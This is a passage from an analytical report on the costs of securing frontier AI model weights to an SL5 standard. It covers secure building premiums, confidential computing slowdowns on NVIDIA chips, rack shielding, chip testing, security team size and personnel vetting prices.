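But only a small part of the Utah site holds servers. Army Technology lists 100,000 square feet of data hall, 900,000 of technical support and offices, and 500,000 of support facilities such as a substation and fuel storage. The engineering company Jacobs' project page, *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah’s growing digital economy*, also includes water treatment, a vehicle inspection building and perimeter security in the $1.2 billion. Nobody has published how much of that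 was spent on security.

A procurement notice from Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists an estimated value of $200 million for the construction work, with an award expected in March 2027. That is $2.0 million to $2.9 million per megawatt, so low that the contract probably leaves out much of the power and cooling equipment.

| Source | Year | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army Corps of Engineers | 2012 | $429 per square foot | Security surcharge only, for an unshielded 7,500-square-foot SCIF |
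| Area Development | 2025 | $350 to $1,000 per square foot | Whole price of a SCIF |
| National Security Agency, Fort Meade | 2025 | $751 per square foot | Whole price of a large operations building |
| National Security Agency, Utah | 2011 | $1.2 billion, or $18.5 million per megawatt | Whole campus, with offices and utilities |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Award expected 2027 | $200 million, or $2.0 million to $2.9 million per megawatt | Probably only part of the project |

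The prices per megawatt of the two classified data centres differ by a factor of at least six. The gap comes mostly from what each price includes, which is a good reason not to treat either as the price of an SL5 site. Security can't explain the gap, since both data centres serve agencies with strict rules.

Prices may also be rising. Area Development reported in 2025 that the government was updating ICD 705 for the first time since 2010, and expected the new version to put more weight on TEMPEST and radio shielding. Defence contractors would generally have four to five years to comply. An AI developer that wanted SL5 halls by 2028 or 2029 might have to compete with them for specialist builders.

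### What a building premium adds each year

A building lasts much longer than the chips inside it, so its price has to be spread over more years. The research group Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, including servers, the building, land, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The model assumes Nvidia's GB200 servers and power from the grid.

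Epoch AI converts the purchase price of equipment and buildings into a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor. For an asset that lasts *n* years, at a yearly discount rate *r*, the usual formula is

factor = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

The discount rate is the return investors expect on the money tied up in the asset. Epoch AI converts upfront spending to an annual cost by multiplying it by 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $100 spent on servers costs $24 a year.

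Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary building with power and cooling equipment but no servers costs a round $10 million per megawatt. A 50 percent security premium adds $5 million per megawatt up front. Multiplying that by 0.13 gives $650,000 a year, or 7.6 percent of the $8.5 million. For the whole gigawatt, the firm pays $5 billion more up front and $650 million more each year.

The added cost is proportional to the assumed price of the building. The same 50 percent premium adds 3.8 percent to the yearly cost if the building costs $5 million per megawatt, and 11.5 percent if it costs $15 million. At $10 million per megawatt, the Corps' surcharges imply a premium of 45 to 64 percent if they are doubled for inflation, and 22 to 32 percent if they are not. So 50 percent is a reasonable figure to test, though the true one could easily be half that.

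How long an asset lasts matters nearly as much as its price. If the firm spent the same $5 million on security equipment that it had to replace along with the servers, the yearly cost would be $1.2 million per megawatt, or 14 percent. Shielding a room therefore costs less per year than spending the same amount on shielding that becomes useless when the next generation of servers arrives.

The building premium's share of the yearly cost also depends on how long the servers last. Epoch AI found that the gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. That $6 billion difference is much larger than the premium, which stays at $650 million in both cases and would be 5 percent of the yearly cost in the first and 9 percent in the second.

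All these figures assume that the firm secures the full gigawatt. If everything it wants to protect fits in 200 megawatts and the rest can stay in ordinary buildings, the premium falls to $130 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the total. Reducing the scope cuts the premium fivefold, a larger change than going from the highest to the lowest plausible construction price would make.

The premium is the same percentage for a 100-megawatt site as for a one-gigawatt site if the price per megawatt is the same. On these numbers, most of the construction cost of high security scales with compute, though it is often treated as fixed, so it gives a large developer little advantage over a small one.

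### One large campus or ten small ones

A fixed number of guard posts adds proportionally less to the cost of a larger site. A 100-megawatt site costs about $850 million a year at Epoch AI's rate, so ten guard posts, which cost $8.8 million a year in total, add about 1 percent. The same ten posts would add about 10 percent at a 10-megawatt site and 0.1 percent at a gigawatt campus, though a larger campus probably needs more of them.

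Ten square sites with the same total area as one large square campus have about 3.2 times as much fence. If the number of guard posts is proportional to fence length, a rough estimate is that the large campus needs 32 posts and the ten small sites need 100 in total. Guards then cost about $28 million a year at the large campus and $88 million at the small sites combined. The difference of $60 million is 0.7 percent of the yearly cost of a gigawatt.

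Ten sites also need ten accreditations, ten sets of alarms and at least ten vestibules. The Defense Department's manual lists consolidating secure spaces among its general design strategies, presumably for reasons like these. But these items all cost little compared with the chips. A firm that already runs sites of a hundred megawatts or more would save perhaps one percent of its yearly costs by merging them.

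The network rules could matter far more. Under the draft standard, each Weight Enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A firm that wants to move more data out of an enclave than its outbound limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several locations. They offer one speculative workaround, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) exchange updates on physical drives once a day.

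The extra fences would then be a minor expense for a firm that trains its largest model across several sites. The firm might have to build one very large enclave and leave some of its existing capacity for other work. A smaller developer whose largest run already fits in one building wouldn't have this problem, so the large firm is at a disadvantage here.

On a single campus, however, one act of sabotage or one long power failure could stop all protected work, and the draft aims to protect availability as well as secrecy. A firm may decide that a second site is worth the cost of duplicating the guards. It can still link the two sites through the wider SL5 Network, using two encryption devices from different suppliers in series so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

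### New construction or retrofit

IAPS, with input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concluded that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way. Its summary gives no figure for the difference. A continuous metal enclosure, for example, is straightforward to install in an empty shell, but in a working data hall, pipes, cable trays and power lines are in the way. Thiergart and colleagues want TEMPEST measures designed into the construction as far as practicable.

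Downtime may cost more than the building work. A gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so switching it off for a month wastes roughly $700 million, minus any savings on electricity. That is slightly more than the 50 percent building premium costs in a year. A firm could reduce the loss by converting one hall at a time, or by doing the work between generations of servers, when the racks have to come out anyway.

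MIRI estimates a much lower cost for retrofitting. Its design puts metal enclosures around groups of eight server racks, with cables, air and cooling water entering through passages with at least two right-angle bends. Inside, a jammer drowns out any hidden radio signal while a separate antenna checks for one. Filters clean the power lines, and inspectors open some servers without warning. The parts would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the computing cluster. If the servers in a gigawatt site cost $25 billion, that is at most $250 million, compared with $5 billion for the building premium in the earlier example.

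The two figures are for different tasks. MIRI was studying how inspectors could verify an international agreement on AI, where the data centre's owner is the one who might cheat. Such an owner loses if inspectors catch it once, whereas a spy who has already copied the weights keeps them even after being caught. MIRI's estimate also comes from a three-week study, covers only the cost of parts, and assumes that the facility already has guards, cameras and fences.

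MIRI accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second. This is too slow for most of what a treaty cheat would want to do, and for stealing a large model, because one terabyte would take about 50 years at 5,000 bits per second. But a typical encryption key is 256 bits long and would leak in about a twentieth of a second. A thief with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, which might be on a drive in transit between two sites. Cheap enclosures could therefore do much to stop the weights from leaking through the walls, but the keys would still need full TEMPEST protection.

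A third option for a developer with an ordinary campus is to leave the old halls as they are and put up a new secure building beside them. The developer would pay the new-construction premium only on the capacity it needs to protect, and could use the old halls to serve customers of its less sensitive models. This works only if the site has spare land and power.

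## Chips, networks and software: designed once, paid for on every machine

The chips, network and software have to protect the weights from an attacker who has already taken over a computer inside the secure hall, because walls and guards do little against such an attacker. Engineers can design these protections once for any number of machines, but each machine then costs more to buy or loses computing power to encryption.

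### What engineers have to design

An AI chip sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, called the host, which loads data onto the chip and sends it instructions. In a normal server the host can read the chip's memory, so an attacker who controls the host can copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can block the host's access to their memory, whatever software the host runs. The chip would receive the weights in encrypted form, decrypt them internally, and encrypt its results before the host could reach them. It would also reject unsigned programs and prove its identity before other machines sent it anything.

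Current chips do only part of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to get data to a protected chip. In one, only the AI chip holds the key, and the host passes along data it can't read. In the other, the host decrypts the data inside its own protected area and re-encrypts it for the chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected host, so a flaw in the host's processor could expose the weights too.

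Even with signed programs, an attacker who controls the host might run several approved operations in an order that copies the weights out. One remedy is chip firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, a developer can bundle many small operations into a few large programs and check that no combination of them leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues note that bundling doesn't require the chip maker's help but may make the developer's own software more complex.

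A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange partial results. The draft standard requires encryption on all links between chips in a Weight Enclave. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's Hopper generation left these links unencrypted when several chips worked together, but Blackwell encrypts them.

Encryption can't protect the weights while the chip is calculating with them, so the draft also calls for tamper protection around the chip's cores and memory. A chip that detects tampering might erase its data. The chip maker also has to guard its design offices and factories, since a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

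The one-way data links in RAND's design for a secure inference centre need their own protocols because the receiver can't report damaged messages to the sender. Instead, the sender must include enough extra data for the receiver to repair them. Engineers can design such a protocol once, but the firm has to buy hardware for each link. The number of links depends mostly on how many separate parts each site has, so the hardware is largely a per-site cost.

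RAND wants mathematical proofs for the most critical components. These proofs cost more when the code is longer and changes more often. Galois' RAND-funded project *High Voltage* set out to verify about 1,200 lines of code that establish secure connections in the WireGuard networking software. The project uses AI because manual verification would not fit its schedule.

AI is making verification cheaper. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes software that translates cryptographic code already in use into the language of a proof checker, where AI systems help complete the proofs. People still have to decide exactly what the code should do. If verification took ten specialists two years at an assumed $500,000 each per year, it would cost $10 million. That is 1 percent of annual training spending at a firm that spends $1 billion,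 and 0.02 percent at one that spends $50 billion.

### Who pays for the design

A chip maker can recover its design costs from everyone who buys the chip. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* markets confidential computing to ordinary businesses with sensitive data as well as to frontier model builders. Suppose designing a set of security features costs $500 million and the company sells five million chips. The features then add $100 to each chip, or 0.25 percent if a chip costs $40,000. The chip maker's fixed cost becomes a per-compute cost for AI developers, and a small developer pays the same percentage as a large one.

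This works only for features that ordinary customers also want. A hospital that rents computing power wants to keep its data from the cloud provider's staff, but it's unlikely to worry about a foreign intelligence service taking a chip apart in a laboratory. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read data passing between the chip and the host, among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing protects against. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", which an OC5 attacker could carry out.

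If only frontier developers wanted the stronger protection and they bought 500,000 chips, the same $500 million would add $1,000, or 2.5 percent, to the cost of each chip. A single firm ordering 100,000 chips would pay an extra $5,000 per chip, or 12.5 percent. A small developer is therefore much better off if larger customers persuade the chip maker to build the feature into every chip.

The largest customers are also the most likely to influence a chip's design before it is final. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and must be in the design before tapeout, when the chip maker sends the finished design to the factory.

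Software costs depend on whether developers share their work. NVIDIA helped adapt SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, to confidential computing, so any developer can use the improvements. A frontier developer with its own private training software has to adapt it alone. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, whether the firm had ten thousand chips or a million.

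Confidential computing also makes this work harder. It disables the chip's performance counters, which engineers use to find slow steps, because they could reveal to an attacker what the chip is doing. One of the chip's timers can also return negative durations, so software that tries several versions of a calculation to find the fastest can choose the wrong one. NVIDIA offers a development mode with the counters switched on, but a firm would have to keep real weights out of it.

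### What encryption costs during use

Confidential computing barely slows calculations inside a chip, but it does slow the movement of data and instructions into and out of the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that sending one instruction to a Blackwell B200 chip took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with confidential computing on. In a test program that sent about 180 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and started it with one instruction, the step took only 4 percent longer.

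Another delay comes from reading out each new token. Software normally starts the next step while the chip is still sending the last result to the host. Confidential computing makes the software wait. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this cut throughput by 34 to 39 percent on Qwen3-8B, a small model. With software that moved the wait to a separate process, a larger model lost almost nothing in most tests and 6.5 percent in the worst one.

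These fixes explain much of the variation in published figures for inference. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1 to 7.5 percent for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 chips, a later version of Blackwell. NVIDIA sells the chips and helped adapt the software it tested, but Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured a similar loss of about 3 percent for a 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s. The loss fell to 1.5 percent on four chips, which exchange less data and still produced 94 percent as many tokens as eight.

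The loss also depends on the workload. On eight chips, the same model lost about 14 percent with answers of 256 tokens and 1 to 4 percent with answers of 2,048 tokens. Reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between chips, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more output.

Older hardware and untuned software lose more output. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single Hopper chip. Protection reduced token output by 15 percent for one model and 17.5 percent for the other (the unprotected chip produced 17.7 and 21.1 percent more tokens than the protected one). An earlier benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found a loss of about 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

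Training matters more for the security share, and protection slows it more. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, and each step took 13 percent longer with protection on. Protection added 11 percent to the step time of a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. When the first model used less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers use to save time and memory, protection added 24 percent.

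Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured performance losses of 18 to 32 percent. Their company, Tinfoil, runs its models under confidential computing, so it has little reason to exaggerate the losses. They fine-tuned existing models, using different software, and the highest losses came from LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less calculation per step, so communication delays take up a larger share of the time. Pretraining a frontier model needs much more calculation per step, so its loss may be nearer the bottom of the range.

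The table gives the main results as a share of normal throughput.

| Source | Chips | Model and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, inference with adapted software | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), inference with adapted software | About 3% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, inference with unadapted software | 30–48% |
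| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, inference | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41B model, training with 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41B model, training with 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43B mixture-of-experts model, training | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning and LoRA | 18% and 32% |
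| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning and LoRA | 21% and 30% |

The two groups disagree about why training slows down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between chips and think software can't remove it. Verma and Drean found that protection adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell. The delay is almost as long on Hopper, where the links carry unencrypted data, so they suspect the chip's firmware. If they're right, NVIDIA could perhaps reduce the delay, but developers couldn't.

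### What happens with thousands of chips

None of these training tests used more than eight chips, while a frontier developer trains on many thousands. Blackwell's confidential mode supports at most eight chips in one protected virtual machine, so a large run would have to connect thousands of these virtual machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that case, but they explain why it is harder.

Normally a network card can read data directly from an AI chip's memory. Confidential computing blocks this on current systems, so data must go through the host at each end. The encrypted path between chip and host carries about 10 gigabytes per second, while a direct link can carry 50.

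Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, including 0.2 seconds for this transfer. The slower path makes the step about 8 percent longer if the chips have to wait, and adds nothing if they can keep calculating during the transfer. Any delay would add to the losses within each group of eight. The actual figure depends on how the developer divides the work.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that protected training on four chips took 8.7 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old and fairly small model. Newer tests show far smaller slowdowns, but the paper also identified a problem that could return at scale. In the method it studied, chips pass data around a ring, and the number of encrypted exchanges grows with the number of chips.

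Newer hardware may reduce the performance loss. NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to a full rack of 72 chips in its Rubin generation, so fewer exchanges have to leave the protected group. A standard called TDISP would let network cards and AI chips exchange encrypted data directly, if the host processor, firmware and drivers all support it. Until such hardware is in use, a developer that trains across more servers may lose a larger percentage of performance than one whose largest run fits on a few.

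The measured slowdowns also come from protection weaker than SL5. Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not test whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on startup software, turned off. A developer could make up for some of the missing physical protection with guards and sealed racks, which don't slow the chips down.

Confidential computing is still likely to be part of SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5 where it is available. They add that the owner of a dangerous model may want to seal its weights from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner's staff can't read them directly. The training overhead would then apply from the first step.

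### A 5 percent loss at two firms

A loss of 5 percent is more than well-tuned inference usually has and about half the lowest measured loss for training. It wastes $50 million a year at a firm that spends $1 billion a year on computing, and $2.5 billion at one that spends $50 billion. The security share from this source is 5 percent at both firms, so the larger one has no advantage.

To get back to its original output, each firm has to buy about 5.3 percent more chips (1/0.95), rather than 5 percent, because the new chips also lose 5 percent. That adds about $53 million for the smaller firm and $2.6 billion for the larger one. Lost output and replacement chips measure the same cost, so an estimate should include only one of them.

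Adding a fixed design cost of $50 million a year brings the total to $100 million at the smaller firm, or 10 percent of its spending, and $2.55 billion at the larger one, or 5.1 percent. Encryption accounts for 98 percent of the larger firm's total.

Scale can also affect the percentage overhead. Suppose a $100 million software project would cut the loss from 12 percent to 5 percent. It would save the smaller firm $70 million a year and the larger one $3.5 billion. The larger firm would recover the cost in under two weeks, while the smaller would need more than a year. A large developer might therefore have a lower percentage loss, unless the smaller one could use software that others had already improved.

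A 12 percent loss would cost more than the secure building in the earlier example, where a 50 percent construction premium added 7.6 percent to a data centre's yearly cost. The effect on other resources is much smaller. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in electricity use, because slower chips spend more time idle. Confidential computing reserved 0.7 of a chip's 183 gigabytes of memory, or 0.4 percent.

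Like the cost of the secure building, the loss of computing falls if the firm protects fewer chips. If only a fifth of its computing takes place in a Weight Enclave, a 5 percent loss there equals 1 percent of its total computing.

### Shielded racks

The draft specification for Weight Enclaves requires shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues may still accept a weaker one.

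If each rack holds 72 chips and draws 130 kilowatts, a gigawatt of computing fills about 7,700 racks. At an assumed price of $100,000 a rack, shielding them would cost $770 million. Spread over time using Epoch AI's factors, that is about $185 million a year if the firm replaces the shielding along with the servers, or $100 million a year if the shielding lasts as long as the building. Those amounts are 2.2 and 1.2 percent of the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. At $30,000 a rack, shielding would be 0.4 to 0.7 percent of the yearly cost.

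Enclosing several racks together, as in MIRI's design, saves metal, because eight ordinary racks side by side have about half the outer surface of eight separate ones. Any frontier developer has enough racks to do this, so the saving does little to favour the largest firms.

### Tests and suppliers

A firm also has to check that its chips work as promised. Thiergart and colleagues want the firm to test a sample before accepting delivery, to see whether the chips block the host from accessing their memory, produce valid proofs of identity and reject unsigned firmware.

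The size of the sample depends mainly on how common a fault is. If a fraction *p* of a very large delivery is faulty, the number of chips the firm must test to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty chip is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a fault in 1 percent of chips, *n* is 299 for a very large delivery and about 294 for a delivery of 10,000 chips, so a delivery a hundred times larger needs only about five more tests. In practice the cost grows faster, because the firm should sample each production batch separately. A million chips arriving in 20 batches need about 6,000 tests. At an assumed $5,000 per test, testing costs $150 per chip for a firm that buys 10,000 chips in a single batch and $30 per chip for one that buys a million.

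Sampling works well for design flaws and faulty batches, but a state could tamper with just a few chips. If ten chips in a delivery have hidden changes, the firm has to test about 26 percent of the delivery for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is about 2,600 chips out of 10,000, or 259,000 out of a million. Testing for a few altered chips is therefore almost entirely a per-compute cost.

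A cheaper approach is to combine thorough tests on a sample with quick checks on every chip. For example, each chip can prove its identity automatically when it starts up. This would expose many counterfeits, but a chip altered in the factory might still hold a genuine key. The draft standard therefore adds physical inspections of critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

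Firms also have to check their suppliers. The draft calls for lists of approved manufacturers, continuous assessment of suppliers, and contracts that pass security rules down to subcontractors. Assessing a factory takes about as much work for a buyer of 10,000 chips as for a buyer of a million, so assessment is mostly a firm-level fixed cost. The cost rises with the number of suppliers, and the draft encourages firms to use more than one where they can.

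Developers may not be able to use some trusted suppliers. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves secure chip manufacturers, is open to private companies only if they are working on a government contract. A developer with such a contract could use the programme for some components.

### Spare machines

Wang and colleagues advise operators running models with protection on similar single-chip systems to start by planning for 15 to 25 percent more capacity. Most of this makes up for slower chips, so adding it to the throughput loss would count the slowdown twice. Repairs are a separate reason to buy spare machines, because a broken rack stays out of service longer when technicians need an escort or replacement parts need inspection.

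Suppose 2 percent of racks are normally out of service and security rules double this to 4 percent. A cautious operator keeps enough spares to cover a week when outages are three standard deviations above average. A site with 100 racks then needs about ten spares instead of six, while one with 10,000 racks needs about 460 instead of 240. The security rules add 3.7 percent to the number of racks at the smaller site and 2.2 percent at the larger one. The larger site has this small advantage because random failures even out across more racks.

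### Why one-time costs come back

The design costs would matter little to any frontier developer if it paid them only once, but they can recur with each new generation of hardware. Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI with Rubin* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive describing an "annual cadence" of new AI supercomputers. The Rubin platform introduced six new chips, and its version of confidential computing is NVIDIA's third.

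Developers moving from Hopper to Blackwell may have to redo some of their software. On Hopper, a switch between the chips could save time by adding up their partial results. Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switch as untrusted, so the chips have to add up the results themselves. Verma and Drean explain that software relying on the switch can stop working in this mode or fall back on slower methods, and they advise developers to rewrite it. They also found that starting a calculation slowed down about fourfold on Blackwell, compared with about 2.5-fold on Hopper.

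A firm can reuse some of its earlier work when it moves to a new generation of AI chips. A verified protocol for one-way links doesn't depend on the chip, and the firm can keep its procedures for signing code and assessing suppliers. But it has to repeat the acceptance tests and the search for harmful combinations of operations. If the racks change shape, it may also need new shielded enclosures.

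Suppose a firm spends $100 million on security design that it expects to last five years, or $20 million a year. If half the work has to be repeated every year for new chips, the yearly cost rises to $60 million, made up of $10 million for the lasting half and $50 million for the rest. That raises the cost of security design from 2 to 6 percent of training spending for a firm that spends $1 billion on training, and from 0.04 to 0.12 percent for one that spends $50 billion.

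The smaller firm could reduce this cost by buying only every second generation, but it would train on less efficient chips some of the time. A larger firm that buys from several chip makers has to repeat much of the design work for each type of chip.

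## Security specialists, vetting and monitoring

The minimum team of security experts is a heavy expense for a small developer but a minor one for a large developer. The remaining staffing costs, for vetting and monitoring, depend mainly on how many people are allowed to work near the weights and whether the developer protects its research ideas as closely as its models.

### The minimum team

At SL2, RAND expects a qualified team to be on call day and night, though the firm can hire an outside company for this. At SL3, RAND expects at least one member of the security team to have hands-on experience of state-level hacking, in attack or defence. It also expects the firm to pay an elite outside team to attack its systems, and to give that team the source code and an employee's login details so that it can imitate a corrupt insider.

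The SL4 team of about 100 also includes a significant number of experts who can discover zero-days in software used around the world. Some staff start inside the protected area and look for ways to get the weights out. Others run a two-tier insider-threat programme. The first tier covers everyone with access to internal systems and is similar to what the US government requires for classified data. People with direct access to the weights also go through reliability checks like those for staff who handle American nuclear weapons. At SL5, RAND adds a group that looks for flaws, similar to Google's Project Zero, which searches for zero-days in widely used products.

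RAND doesn't break down its figure of 100, but adding up shifts and roles gives a similar number. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, as it does for guards. The table uses five people per post for shift work and RAND's minimum for specialists in state attackers. Its other numbers are guesses at the smallest group that could do the job.

| Function | People at SL4 | People at SL5 | Basis |
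|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and response | 20 | 20 | Four posts around the clock |
| Specialists in state attackers | 10 | 10 | RAND's minimum |
| Building and maintaining security layers | 12 | 24 | Three engineers for each of four or eight layers |
| Finding unknown flaws | 5 | 15 | A few experts at SL4, a dedicated group at SL5 |
| Internal attack tests | 10 | 10 | Five people for computers, five for buildings and staff |
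| Insider threats and vetting | 12 | 12 | Investigators, lawyers and personnel staff |
| Suppliers and hardware inspection | 10 | 10 | Two groups of five |
| Approving sensitive code and commands | 10 | 10 | Two posts around the clock |
| Management and records | 9 | 9 | About one for every ten others |
| Total | 98 | 120 | |

The SL4 total is close to RAND's, though this is weak support because most of the inputs are guesses. One person could sometimes fill two roles, such as an expert in state attackers who also leads the attack tests, so a lean SL5 team might have 100 people.

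A staff of 120 specialists would cost $60 million a year, assuming $500,000 each for pay, benefits and equipment. Another $10 million for outside attack testers brings the total to $70 million. That is 7 percent of training spending at a firm that spends $1 billion a year on training, and 0.14 percent at one that spends $50 billion. If each specialist costs $300,000, the total is $46 million, and at $1 million each it is $130 million. Some of the layer engineers may also adapt the firm's training software to secure chips, so a full estimate should count them only once.

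A small developer can't avoid much of this cost by outsourcing. It can hire outside testers to attack its systems for a few months a year, but SL4, as RAND defines it, bars third parties from the protected area that holds the weights, so employees would have to respond to alarms there. An outside company could monitor the developer's email and office network. Two small developers could more easily share a team that looks for software flaws, because both probably run much of the same software.

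Developers may be limited by the supply of specialists as well as by money. Few people have hands-on experience of attacking or defending against a capable state, and every developer that aims for SL4 needs at least ten of them. If several developers tried to hire them at once, salaries would rise, and the firms with the largest budgets would probably outbid the others.

### Five sensitivity levels

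The draft SL5 standard requires a firm to assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The firm must review each assignment once a year. Thiergart and colleagues outline the main differences between the levels but leave the detailed definitions to a separate framework document.

| Level | Vetting | Rescreening | Monitoring | Obligations | Entering a Red Zone |
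|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and background checks | Every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring | Constant escort |
| SenL-3 | The same form, deeper checks | More often than SenL-1 | More intensive | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Constant escort |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | More often again | More intensive again | Notice of travel | Constant escort |
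| SenL-5 | Interviews, as at SenL-4 | Every 13 months | Close monitoring of work on protected systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | No escort, but a second authorised person must be present |

The disclosure form is a private version of SF-86, the long questionnaire for American security clearances. Even an accountant at sensitivity level 1 (SenL-1) has to complete it. Employees at outside suppliers who work on critical hardware also get a sensitivity level, so more people need vetting than the firm employs.

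RAND's SL3 benchmarks call for extensive screening every six months for everyone who can access the weights or other sensitive systems, about twice as often as for SenL-5 employees under the draft.

### The price of a background check

The closest official comparison is a Tier 5 investigation, which the US government uses for Top Secret clearances. The blog post *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company* gives its price as $5,355 in fiscal year 2025 and $5,890 in fiscal year 2026. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts these investigations, has kept the 2026 rates for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A Tier 3 investigation, for a Secret clearance, costs $455.

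Suppose a private SenL-5 check costs the same as a Tier 5 check. Repeating it every 13 months would cost about $5,400 a year per person. If a simpler check at the Tier 3 price were enough for everyone else, repeating it every 18 months would cost about $300 a year per person. A firm with 5,000 employees, 100 of them at SenL-5, would then pay roughly $2 million a year. If all 5,000 needed SenL-5 checks, it would pay $27 million a year.

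That larger bill is plausible because anyone who uses the SL5 Network has to work in a Red Zone. A firm that does all its research on that network therefore needs the highest level for most of its researchers, even those who never touch the weights.

The US government ended nearly all repeated investigations at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, according to the progress report *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026). DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists a price of $91.80 per person per year, which covers automated record checks, follow-up on alerts and decisions about who keeps a clearance. At that price, vetting 5,000 people would cost $459,000 a year. But the service depends on the government's access to records and its power to decide who keeps a clearance. A private firm has neither, so it may have to pay for repeated checks.

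Automated record checks don't replace monitoring of what people do at work. If one investigator costing $300,000 a year can closely monitor 50 employees, monitoring adds $6,000 per person per year, slightly more than vetting. RAND cites a Defense Department study in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information. Training staff to report such signs could catch some cases that software misses, at little cost.

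Waiting for vetting to finish costs a firm more than the investigation itself. Another post from the same blog, *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, reports that Top Secret investigations averaged 57 days in early 2026, down from 163 days in mid-2025. The full process for high-risk positions took 205 days at the last count, against a target of 75. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If an employee who costs $500,000 a year can do only half the job for 205 days, the firm loses $140,000, or 24 times the price of the investigation. Provisional access during vetting, which the draft standard allows with extra controls, would reduce the loss.

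### What private vetting can't do

A private investigator can check court records, call former employers and interview referees, but can't search an intelligence agency's files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say firms may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. They list this problem first among the draft's open questions.

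The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later working copy of part of the standard, sets out two options. A firm could partner with the government and use its investigators, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority. Or it could use the SenL levels without the government's participation. If the government did most of the vetting, the firm's cost would depend on whether the government charged for it.

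AI companies may get government help with vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Nevo also names personnel security as one of the main needs of a national SL5 programme.

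Government help could bring a new cost if it came with limits on employees' nationality. Just Security reports that officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected. A firm that had to replace 500 foreign researchers, at an assumed $200,000 to recruit each successor, would spend $100 million, compared with about $3 million for 500 Tier 5 investigations.

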